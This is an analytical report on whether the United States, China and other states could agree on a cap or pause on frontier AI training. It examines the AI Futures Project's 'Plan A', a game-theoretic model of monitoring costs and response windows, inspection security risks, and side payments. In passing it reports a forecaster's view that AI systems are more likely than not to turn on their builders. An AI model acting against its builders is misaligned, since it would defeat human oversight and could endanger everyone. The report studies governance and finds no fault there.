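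Taiwan would also worry about its security, which other countries have reason to care about partly because they depend on its chip factories. If a treaty let both the United States and China audit those factories, Taiwan would have to admit inspectors from a government that claims its territory, and compensation for lost orders would not make up for that.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want to host large data centres. In 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Under a training cap, such a site could still be used to run models, so its owners might lose only part of their investment. Nor would these countries lose free access to chips, because they already need American approval for the most advanced ones.

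According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a US rule announced on 16 November 2026 requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* explains that Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in third countries. Importers that expect more such rules may be attracted to a treaty that gives them predictable access to chips.

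For middle powers, a low cap could be worse than a high one, even though their firms train smaller models. MIRI's limit is so low that even DeepSeek-R1 exceeded it in January 2025. A French or Canadian firm trying to match today's best models would face the same limit, while American companies kept selling models they had already trained. A cap at the level of today's largest runs would give that firm room to catch up. The Netherlands has interests on both sides, because ASML is a large shareholder in the French AI company Mistral.

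Countries with no frontier industry have almost no investment to lose under a cap, but they may have the most to gain from cheap AI in medicine, farming and education. Many of them rely on models that developers publish for anyone to download, and a strict agreement would probably stop new releases of the most capable ones. In July 2026 Xi Jinping warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). These countries could reasonably see a cap as another case of rich states closing a route to growth after using it themselves.

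### Why a freeze favours the leader

Four designs could slow frontier AI by a similar amount but divide the costs between the United States and China very differently.

| Design | What happens to the American lead |
|---|---|
| Low cap, with existing models still in use | Both sides keep what they have, so the better American models stay better |
| Freeze at each country's present level | The lead becomes permanent |
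| Equal limit on yearly growth | The ratio between the two stays the same |
| Common ceiling at the American level | The lead disappears when China reaches the ceiling |

Under the MIRI draft, the better American models would stay in use, while China could not do the training it would need to match them. A low cap would therefore preserve the American lead, even though it may look like the most equal option because the same limit applies to everyone.

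Limiting the growth of training compute would prolong China's lag behind the United States. Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind, frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, and the gap is entirely due to compute. American runs then use about 2.9 times as much compute as Chinese ones, because 5^(8/12) ≈ 2.9. If an agreement lets both sides only double the compute of their runs each year, that ratio stays at 2.9, but China needs almost 19 months instead of eight to reach the present American level. Better algorithms could shorten this delay.

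A follower therefore has good reason to demand parity, meaning the right to reach the leader's level, as Japan eventually did over warships. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a column in Townhall, recounts a May 2026 exchange between the columnist and a counterpart in Beijing. When the columnist brought up the nuclear agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union gradually built after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". This is only one remark, but it suggests why a promise of stability may not reassure the side that is behind.

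Even with parity in training, a country with more chips might keep an advantage, because it could run more copies of a model of the same quality and so do more research or military planning. An article in Lawfare proposes that the United States and China create a joint laboratory, OpenSeek, and split the compute for running models roughly equally. The proposal would require the United States to give up an advantage in chips as well as in models.

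The invented figures below use the break-even test to illustrate the conflict. Each side gives up some income under either a freeze or a common ceiling. A freeze also protects the United States from being overtaken, a gain of 2 for it, and leaves China permanently behind, a loss of 3 for China. A common ceiling has the opposite effects.

| State and design | Income given up | Position given up | Total cost | Cut in risk needed |
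|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, freeze | 5 | −2 | 3 | 3 points |
| United States, common ceiling | 5 | 3 | 8 | 8 points |
| China, freeze | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 points |
| China, common ceiling | 4 | −2 | 2 | 2 points |

Suppose both governments expect either design to cut the risk by 6 points. The United States would accept the freeze but reject the ceiling, and China would do the opposite. They would not agree, even though either design would bring them a combined benefit of 12 and a combined loss of 10. If both expected a cut of more than 7 points, both would accept the freeze, and above 8 points both would accept either design. A shared fear of catastrophe can therefore produce an agreement only if it is strong enough to outweigh the change in relative power.

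The size of the gap also matters. If the two countries were level, a freeze and a common ceiling would be the same, neither country would gain or lose position, and on these figures any expected cut above 5 points would be enough for both.

### AI 2040: Plan A

One of the most detailed attempts to find terms that both countries would accept is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story about an agreement called Plan A, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation and not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed author, explains the agreement in *Introducing Plan A*. It would work roughly as follows:

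1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. The few companies that design and make them may sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check this.
2. Both countries trace existing chips through customer records and the size and power use of data centres. The project expects them to find 98.5%.
3. The owners move these chips to licensed data centres that the other country can inspect.
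4. Companies continue training under a ceiling on AI abilities, which both countries raise at the same rate and at the same time.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to make more capable AI safe.

Plan A would set a moving ceiling on what models can do, enforced through control of compute, rather than a fixed cap on FLOP. It would also require AI companies to publish how they train their models. Kokotajlo expects this openness and the slower pace to let other companies and countries catch up, which he favors because it would prevent a small group from controlling the most powerful AI. In the table above, this corresponds to the United States accepting a common ceiling.

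The project's first argument for American acceptance is that a joint agreement, unlike a unilateral slowdown, would not let China pass the United States. Kokotajlo adds two reasons specific to AI. He thinks that under current conditions, AI systems are more likely than not to turn on their builders. He also argues that whoever controlled superintelligence inside the United States could use it to end American democracy, which nobody could easily do with nuclear weapons. An agreement would therefore protect the United States, as the leading country, from its own AI as well as from China.

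The costs in the story are also low. Rodriguez and Cox note that the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, despite the agreement. A government that believed this forecast would expect to give up little that it could use in the near future. But people who doubt that AI could cause such growth usually also doubt that it could cause a catastrophe, so the forecast will mostly reassure those who already fear AI.

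According to the project, China has the same fears and an extra reason to accept, since it is losing the race and an enforced tie would be an improvement. The argument is stronger for China than for the United States, because the story is meant to show every government except the American one behaving realistically. It assumes that the United States has a wise president who makes only good choices. It therefore gives reasons why Washington should accept Plan A, but little evidence that it would.

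Kokotajlo's estimates show why he favours the deal despite its risks. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A. If "more likely than not" means at least 50% without the plan, then the plan reduces the danger by at least 35 percentage points, which would justify giving up a third of the value of survival. The reduction is smaller if the deal may fail. Friedman reports that the project puts the chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years at about 48%. If a collapse brought back the full 50% danger, and the 15% applies only when the deal lasts, the overall danger under Plan A would be about 32%, a reduction of about 18 points. That still far outweighs most plausible losses from the deal, but for a government that put the danger at 2%, the reduction could be at most 2 points.

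Rodriguez and Cox give the authors' probability that something like Plan A will happen as 5–20%, while Friedman gives 3–15% for individual authors. Both ranges imply that they expect it not to happen.

### Would those terms suit both sides?

Friedman thinks the project has mistaken a shared interest for a deal both sides would accept. China would want access to American research, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, and Washington would probably reject those terms for the same reason. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. Inspections could show whether each side was keeping its promises, but they could not make the terms acceptable to both.

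The invented figures above partly support Friedman. At an expected cut of 6 points, no design would be acceptable to both without payments, even with perfect inspections. But his argument depends on how governments weigh the danger against relative power. At 10 points, both would accept either design. Friedman is probably right about governments that see AI mainly as a source of power, and the project could be right about governments that have come to fear it.

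Other critics doubt that China would think it needs a deal. They point out that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else, and that the United States' lead of about eight months in AI may shrink. Even if that lead would give the United States overwhelming power, Chinese leaders might not see this in time. The authors concede that their argument would be much weaker if China caught up or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But they reply that if China were catching up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because a country that is falling behind usually wants one more than the leader does.

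This reply answers the objection about China but makes the United States the obstacle instead. If the country that is ahead tends to refuse a cap, China would tend to refuse one too if it took the lead. Agreement looks most likely when the two countries are close or when neither knows who will win, though even then each may overestimate its own chances.

The critics also object that Plan A has no procedure for deciding which AI research to forbid. The two governments would see each other's work and argue about it, and each could ultimately force the destruction of the other's new data centres. Under a scheme called mutually assured compute destruction, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each could destroy the other's if the deal collapsed. A government that agreed to this would accept a definite danger from its main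 rival to avoid an uncertain one from AI, and it would want to know how disputes would be settled before either side resorted to destroying data centres.

The authors reply that they deliberately left the procedure open and would welcome a better one, and that openness backed by this threat would still improve on the present situation. That may be true for the world as a whole, but a negotiator has to estimate what the deal is worth to one country, and without rules for disputes that estimate could vary enormously. Friedman adds that vulnerable data centres could tempt either side to strike first in a crisis or a false alarm.

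The AI Futures Project estimated that a secret Chinese project would have less than a 10% chance of winning the race, and concluded that it was not worth trying. A reader of its blog objected that China might still sign the agreement and continue in secret, because slowing the United States would be a success even if the secret project failed. However, China would also be slowing most of its own work, and if the secret project were discovered, China could lose a deal that had given it parity.

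Kokotajlo has since changed his view and now thinks the United States should begin by regulating its own companies, then invite China to match the rules. He argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because much Chinese progress builds on American progress. If so, the United States could gain more safety by acting alone than the six-month estimate of Scher and colleagues suggests. For example, if half of China's progress depends on copying American advances, China would need 16 months to close an eight-month gap after the Americans stopped. But nobody knows the real share, and it would probably fall once Chinese companies could no longer rely on new American models.

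### What the two governments have said

President Trump has repeatedly rejected limits since September 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in the middle of that month, and that Trump told reporters two days later that whoever wins with AI wins.

Trump gave fuller reasons on 26 September, just after a summit with Xi in Washington. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports him as saying that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared warnings about AI to other fears he considers hoaxes, such as climate change. He said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and should not cooperate with it on the technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

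Those remarks fit the break-even test closely. Trump does not believe in the danger, so he expects a cap to reduce risk very little. He also expects a large loss of position, because he believes the United States is ahead. Evidence that the lead is small would therefore not change his mind unless he also came to take the danger more seriously.

His most recent statement is slightly more mixed. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. But he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would control or stifle the technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports that he opposed "robust" regulation, which would be a broader objection. Neither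 version seems to leave room for a compute cap.

Xi met Trump in Shenzhen the same day. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chinese state media present this as part of a broader relationship of "strategic stability". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for that relationship.

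Xi sounds more open to an agreement than Trump, but in his reported remarks he has not proposed a limit on training or offered inspections. He has mostly asked for cooperation, open-source AI and help for developing countries. A country that is behind in AI loses little by asking for these things, and China would benefit if the United States shared more. The test of China's willingness would be a real concession, such as access to its data centres.

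Actions since September point towards more competition. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including India, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. The new chip rule followed the next day, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it. According to Head Topics, Trump has also suggested that NVIDIA could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. Those sales would preserve the American lead while making money from it, which is close to the opposite of Plan A.

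These statements are better evidence about the next two years than about the decade. *AI 2040* places the American decision after the 2028 presidential election, and a new president might judge the danger and the lead differently. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They have agreed to improve communication about AI risks, but this does not commit either of them to a limit.

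### Approval at home

Even a president who wanted a cap would need support at home. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiations as two-level games, in which each government bargains both with other governments and with the domestic groups whose approval it needs. A country's "win-set", in Putnam's terms, is the set of agreements those groups would approve. A deal between two countries is possible only if their win-sets overlap.

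Suppose the United States has an eight-month lead over China, and the only open issue is how much of it China may close. The president would let China close all of it, but the Senate would approve no more than three months, and leaders in Beijing need at least five to satisfy the Party and the military. No agreement is possible, even though the president would accept Beijing's terms. If a serious accident persuaded the Senate to accept six months, any figure from five to six would be acceptable to both sides.

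A negotiator can benefit when few deals would win approval at home. An American president who wanted to give up only three months could say truthfully that the Senate would reject more, and China might then lower its demand. Chinese leaders also face domestic limits, but they may find it harder to convince Washington of this because outsiders cannot watch the Party's internal debates. If both sides use this tactic, they may leave no room for a deal.

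Putnam also distinguished between a government that breaks its word on purpose and one that cannot get its promise approved. The Clinton administration had the second problem with the Kyoto Protocol. With all 100 senators present, 34 could block a compute treaty. A president could try to avoid needing the Senate's consent by making an executive agreement, but the next president could abandon it more easily than a treaty. China would have to consider that before giving inspectors access.

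Senate approval would not be enough to secure a cap, because private companies, Congress, the courts and state governments could each delay or weaken it after the president had agreed to it. Friedman points out that companies own the laboratories and data centres, that Congress controls spending, and that the courts would hear claims about property and constitutional rights. State governments also influence energy and construction. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation and considers major legislation unlikely before a serious incident. The Republican losses in the November midterm elections might change this, but neither party has made a compute cap its policy.

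The companies may be less of an obstacle than Plan A expected. Plan A predicted strong opposition from the leading developers, which would lose the chance to accumulate enormous power. But by September, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, according to Garekar, although Trump and his allies dismissed their concerns as exaggerated or self-serving. Supporting a slowdown in general is also much easier than accepting a particular ceiling, especially one that lets Chinese companies catch up.

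Public anger at AI companies could make a cap easier or harder to achieve. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that if AI became the main election issue, candidates would compete to offer the simplest answer, which might be to nationalize the companies. Private owners could then no longer block a cap, but a government that owned the leading laboratories might value their lead even more.

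Domestic politics in other countries would matter too. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the objection that Canadian voters would never let China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if the reason was that the United States could easily seize them. He does not think it would be especially hard to get Canada to agree if the economic terms were good. But Canadians would be agreeing to host a target in any conflict between the United States and China, and their government would have to defend that at the next election.

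## When does checking compliance cost more than states gain?

If the United States and China settled on terms for a pause in frontier AI development, each would still have to check that the other was complying. Checking costs money and may reveal secrets, so it reduces what each state gains from the agreement. If checking cancels out the whole gain, a state will refuse terms it would have accepted from a rival it trusted.

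In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan calculates when checking compliance starts to cost more than states gain. He chose many of the numbers for illustration, so his dates are useful mainly for comparing one set of conditions with another, not as forecasts.

### The four payoffs

Gan considers two states, a leader and a follower six months behind. They agree to stop developing more capable models for 36 months while continuing safety research. At a given review date, each state either complies or secretly starts developing again. A state can then end up in one of four positions.

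| Position | Symbol | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both states comply | C | 2.5 |
| It breaches and its rival does not answer | T | 3.2 |
| Both states race | R | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | S | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each state does better by breaching the agreement, whatever its rival does. If the rival complies, breaching yields a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5, and if the rival also breaches, it yields 1.0 instead of 0.6. Both states therefore breach and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 from mutual compliance.

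These values depend on what a state cares about and how dangerous it thinks each path is. In the example, survival is worth 1 to each state and full strategic control is worth another 4. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Active development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each state expects half of the control if both pause or both race, while a state whose breach goes unanswered gets all of it. So:

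- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

The gain from cooperating is C − R = 1.5, of which 0.9 comes from lower risk and 0.6 from saved development costs. The example assumes that a pause leaves each state's share of control unchanged, so it leaves out the dispute over whether to freeze the American lead or let China catch up.

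### How much monitoring would deter a breach?

Let *m* be the intensity of monitoring, the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a continuing breach. Let *w* be the response window, the number of months a state has to detect and answer a breach before it becomes decisive. If inspectors are equally likely to discover the breach at any moment, the chance that they miss it for the whole window is e^(−*mw*).

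When inspectors discover a breach in time, the other state restarts its own development and the breaching state gets only R. When they miss it, the breaching state gets T. Complying is at least as good as this gamble if:

C ≥ e^(−*mw*) × T + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × R

The cost of monitoring does not appear because each state has already paid it, whether or not it then complies. Subtracting R from both sides and taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters a breach:

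*m* ≥ ln((T − R) / (C − R)) / *w*

In the example, ln(2.2 / 1.5) is about 0.383. At the start of the pause the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so the window is 12 months and *m* must be at least 0.0319. At that rate inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breach, with only about a 32% chance of discovering it within the window. This is just enough to deter a breach, because a 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0 are together worth 2.5, the same as complying.

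Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, recommends this kind of standard for an AI safety pact. She considers perfect verification impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that states do better by complying.

The calculation also requires a believable threat. A state that discovers a breach must prefer restarting to waiting, and here it does, since R is 1.0 and S is 0.6. But R falls as racing becomes more dangerous. If the other figures stay the same, R drops below S once the probability of catastrophe in a race exceeds about 53%. The state that discovered the breach would then rather wait than race, its rival would know this, and no amount of monitoring would deter anyone. A government that shared Kokotajlo's view that AI is more likely than not to turn on its builders would be close to that point. Fear of catastrophe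 makes a pause more valuable, but it can also weaken the threat that holds the pause together. (States might have other ways to punish a breach, such as sanctions, which the example leaves out.)

### How much monitoring would states pay for?

Each state pays a cost η for every unit of monitoring. It joins only if cooperation, after this cost, is worth at least as much as the race it would face by refusing. That sets the most monitoring it will accept:

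C − η*m* ≥ R, so *m* ≤ (C − R) / η

With η at 27, the limit is 1.5 / 27, or about 0.0556. An agreement is possible only if this limit is at least as high as the amount needed for deterrence. Combining the two conditions gives the shortest response window that can support an agreement:

*w* ≥ η × ln((T − R) / (C − R)) / (C − R) = 27 × 0.383 / 1.5 ≈ 6.89 months

Gan calls this the critical window. Each state must gain more from cooperating than it spends on monitoring, so the limit depends on the state that gains less or spends more.

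At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months and the agreement passes. Each state gains 1.5 over the 1.0 it would get from racing. The necessary monitoring costs it 0.86, more than half of that gain, and leaves it with 1.64.

A government may want more safety than this minimum provides. If it insists that no more than one breach in ten succeed, *m* would have to be ln(10) / 12, or about 0.19, at the start of the pause, which would cost more than three times the gain from cooperating. At the highest intensity that both states would pay for, a breach at the start would succeed 51% of the time. The unit cost would have to fall from 27 to below 8 to meet the one-in-ten standard.

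### Why the response window shrinks

During the pause neither state improves its models, so the gap between them stays the same. But both keep building data centres, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that breaches in month 24 starts with the same models it had in month 0 but 16 times as much compute. It catches up faster than it would have in month 0, so the leader has less time to notice and respond.

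The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying what the leader has discovered. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, then:

catch-up time = ln(1 + δ*G* / *a*) / δ

Here *G* is the gap, δ is the share of it that copying closes each month, and *a* is the monthly progress from the follower's own research. Suppose the gap is 30 units, copying closes 13% of it a month, and the follower's research adds 1 unit a month. The follower at first advances by 4.9 units a month, and at that pace it is about six months behind. But once the leader stops, copying adds less each month as the gap shrinks, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up. If more compute has raised its own research to 2 units a month by the time it breaches the agreement, it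 needs 8.3 months, and at 4 units a month it needs 5.2.

Gan's full model also lets research accelerate during the catch-up. He takes the six-month lag and the initial 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements, then calculates how the catch-up time changes.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of the monitoring needed (27 × *m*) | Value of cooperating after that cost | Better than racing (1.0)? |
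|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breach, but the states would rather race than pay for the inspections. A verification standard that works at the start can fail later. Taking ten months to detect a breach would be soon enough if the breach began at month 0, but if it began at month 12, the follower would overtake the leader before the breach was detected.

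If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months and cooperation would remain possible through month 31.8. The example stops applying at that point because the pause would end on schedule before a breach could succeed. If monitoring cost twice as much, the states would need a window of 13.79 months. They never have one that long, so they would not agree in the first place.

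If a state needs one month to restart after discovering a breach, the last possible date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it needs two months, the date moves to month 10.9. The date also moves to month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of six. The pause in Plan A, by contrast, is meant to last five years.

These dates apply to an agreement that restricts what states do with their chips but not how many they have. If an agreement also stopped compute from growing, a late breach would be no faster than an early one. That might make monitoring easier but the agreement harder to negotiate, because it would hurt Taiwan, the Netherlands and other chip suppliers much more.

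### When rivals are nearly equal

The two countries seemed most likely to agree on terms when they were close, because neither would be giving up a clear lead. But closeness makes an agreement harder to enforce, because a follower that is nearly level needs less time to overtake the leader. A follower that relies more on its own research than on copying also needs less time.

| Rivals | Window at the start (months) | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
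|---|---|---|
| Six months apart, 81% of the follower's progress from copying (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Six months apart, 41% from copying | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Six months apart, no copying | 6.0 | Never |
| Six months apart, no copying, equal compute | 4.4 | Never |
| Equal in models and compute, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal in models and compute, a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never |

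Between equals, a breach puts one state ahead at once, so the last two rows instead measure the window by how large a lead that state needs before its rival can no longer respond. Gan measures this lead in months of full-speed progress from the start of the period he models.

In the main example, the follower does only as much research of its own as it could with 1.7% of the leader's compute. If that understates Chinese research, the real window for an agreement is shorter. Without copying, a follower with half the leader's compute must be at least 7.3 months behind for an agreement to be possible even at the start. CAISI estimates that China is eight months behind, just over that minimum. A follower with as much compute as the leader would have to be 11.6 months behind.

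Cheaper monitoring therefore matters most for close rivals. A follower with equal compute and a six-month lag needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the follower in the main example. The two states cannot agree at the original monitoring cost, but they can at half that cost, because they would then need a window of 3.45 months and have one of 4.4 months.

### Unequal stakes

The main example gives each state half of the control if they race, but a state with a head start would probably expect more. Suppose the leader expects 55% and the follower 45%. The follower's payoffs become:

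- C = 0.9 × (1 + 1.8) − 0.2 = 2.32
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 1.8) − 0.8 = 0.88
- T = 3.2, as before

The follower's gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 1.44, while its gain from an unanswered breach, compared with a race, rises from 2.2 to 2.32. So the follower is harder to deter and willing to give up less for monitoring. Its critical window rises to 8.94 months, and cooperation is possible only through month 10.8. If the leader expects 60%, cooperation is possible only through month 2.9.

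Cooperation lasts longer when the follower gets a larger share. At 55%, it lasts through month 25.7. The leader therefore has a reason to offer better terms even if it cares nothing about fairness, because a follower that would get little under the agreement has more to gain from breaking it.

### Safety research as part of the agreement

An agreement could also require both states to do the same amount of safety research. In Gan's simulation, the follower would otherwise learn about safety only half as fast as the leader at full speed. If the follower matches the leader's research during a 36-month pause, the probability of a global catastrophe falls from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about 32%.

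He then applies the same proportional cut to the main example, lowering the risk from 10% to 6.8%. This raises C from 2.5 to about 2.6. Complying becomes more attractive compared with a breach, and both states are willing to pay more for monitoring. The critical window shrinks to 5.44 months, and cooperation remains possible through month 25.5.

Inspectors would also have to check the safety research. The extra time remains as long as this raises the unit cost of monitoring by less than 27%. An increase that small seems plausible if the same inspectors already have access to the training clusters, but nobody has tested it.

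### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

The values that the example assigns to survival and control are not based on evidence, and Gan does not claim they are. He also runs the example with the risks from the scenario behind his simulation, where a race has an 80% probability of catastrophe and a full pause has a 2.3% probability. At first, the leader would rather wait than respond to a breach. Safety research makes a race safer over time, so the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4.

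In a milder version, a race carries a 28% risk. The threat is believable from the beginning, but avoiding the race is worth so much less that cooperation lasts only through month 0.1. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 5.3. Because plausible-looking inputs produce such different results, the figure of 18.9 months should carry little weight in a negotiation. The direction of the effects is more dependable, since any breach becomes faster as compute grows.

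The example also treats a breach as decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader, which may be too strict. In the simulation, a follower that breaches at the start and goes unanswered for all 36 months overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. The breach is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead to gain something, such as a military advantage. On the other hand, the example assumes that the leader's own window stays at 12 months. If it shrinks with growing compute in the same way as between equals, the last date is earlier, at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

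An agreement that passes both tests can hold but may not, because racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that if both states race, neither can do better by changing its choice alone. If each expects the other to breach, both will, even after paying for the inspectors. The game also includes only two states and covers one review date at a time. Repeated reviews might make cooperation easier because each state would have future benefits to lose. False alarms, which the game excludes, might make cooperation harder.

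### The security cost of inspection

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that those costs are usually negligible compared with the cost of an arms race or a war. They think the larger problem is that inspectors learn things a rival could use in a conflict.

In their model, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Monitoring therefore has a lower and an upper limit, as in the pause example, but here the upper limit depends on security rather than money. If inspections were free and revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of monitoring would always support a deal. When even modest inspections expose serious weaknesses, the lower limit may exceed the upper one.

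The Washington Naval Treaty avoided this problem because it did not need inspectors. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, where spies and newspapers could follow their construction. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, and the powers never agreed on such limits. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

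After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam himself, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even after it had suspended its programmes. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and Coe and Vaynman argue that the dispute contributed to the 2003 war. Similarly, if China refused inspectors access to a data centre, that would not prove that it was cheating there.

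*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies technologies that have both civilian and military uses. It compares missile silos, which are easy to recognise from a distance, with biotechnology, where the same equipment might make beer, vaccines or weapons. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large AI data centres somewhere between the two. Their size and power use make them visible, but the same chips can serve customers, train a forbidden model or support an intelligence agency. A monitor checking how the chips are used may also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work.

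Either the United States or China might lose more from inspections. During the Cold War, the United States believed that its openness already gave the Soviet Union much of what inspections would reveal, so it favoured them more than the Soviet Union did. China may resist inspections for a similar reason. But American companies have more advanced training methods, and a leak would help Chinese developers catch up, which could partly defeat the purpose of monitoring. In the pause example, halving the rate of copying lengthens the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months, so inspections that increased copying would shorten it.

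In the pause example, an agreement is possible at the start only if the total cost per unit of monitoring, including the security cost, is at most about 47 (12 × 1.5 / 0.383). The resource cost is 27, so exposure can add at most 20. If exposure added 5 for the United States and 25 for China, China's total would be 52 and China would refuse. This probably understates the problem, because some of China's loss would be a gain for the United States.

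### Can narrower inspections solve the problem?

Negotiators have sometimes reduced the security risk of inspections by asking to see less. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of nearly any missile-related site, at any time, to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections either. They later proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that could identify any banned missile leaving the site but would not reveal the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also came to think that their military was mainly hiding waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987, even though the Americans knew some violations might escape the narrower checks.

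Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) calls the general principle demonstrable control. A monitoring tool should collect only what the treaty requires, and the inspected state should be able to confirm that it does. Some exposure is unavoidable, however. If the treaty requires a state to declare where its military bases are, the declaration also gives other states a list of targets, and no filter can prevent that.

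For AI, one precaution is to build AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends. Cryptographic zero-knowledge proofs could in principle show that a computation obeyed a rule without revealing anything else about it. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) roughly estimates that such a proof would need 500,000 times as much computation, and notes that earlier versions do not hide the model's architecture. On-site inspection is available now, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes it as labour-intensive and unsuited to continuous monitoring.

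Another option is a third party that sees everything and reports only whether each state is complying. Both states would have to trust it to report violations and to keep out spies. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would instead have the treaty's technical body pass all its information, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Each government could then check the evidence itself, which matters if it distrusts the body, but it would also receive everything the inspectors learn about the other.

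Better analysis software will not necessarily reduce the risk of spying, because software that is good at detecting a forbidden training run may also reveal a laboratory's schedule or a country's reserves of computing power from the same records. A state also has to consider what a rival might infer from stored data years later. Daley warns of a cycle in which a state restricts access because it fears spying, its rival becomes less sure that it is complying, and the rival then demands more access.

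Governments also disagree about how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They disagreed about procedures as well, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which would have required inspections.

Narrower methods may also cost more to run. Suppose one such method reduces China's exposure cost from 25 to 10 per unit of monitoring but raises the resource cost from 27 to 35. China's total cost falls from 52 to 45, so an agreement becomes possible. But the critical window would be about 11.5 months, and the follower's catch-up time would fall below that length within about two months of the start of the pause.

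## Can payments or shared access win over states that would lose?

A state that loses from the cap itself would still lose even if inspections were affordable. The states that gain could win its consent with a side payment, either money or something else it values, such as chips or access to AI models.

If A gains 30, B gains 10 and C loses 8, A and B can pay C any total between 8 and 40 without leaving any state worse off. A could pay up to 30 alone, but B would have to contribute to anything above that.

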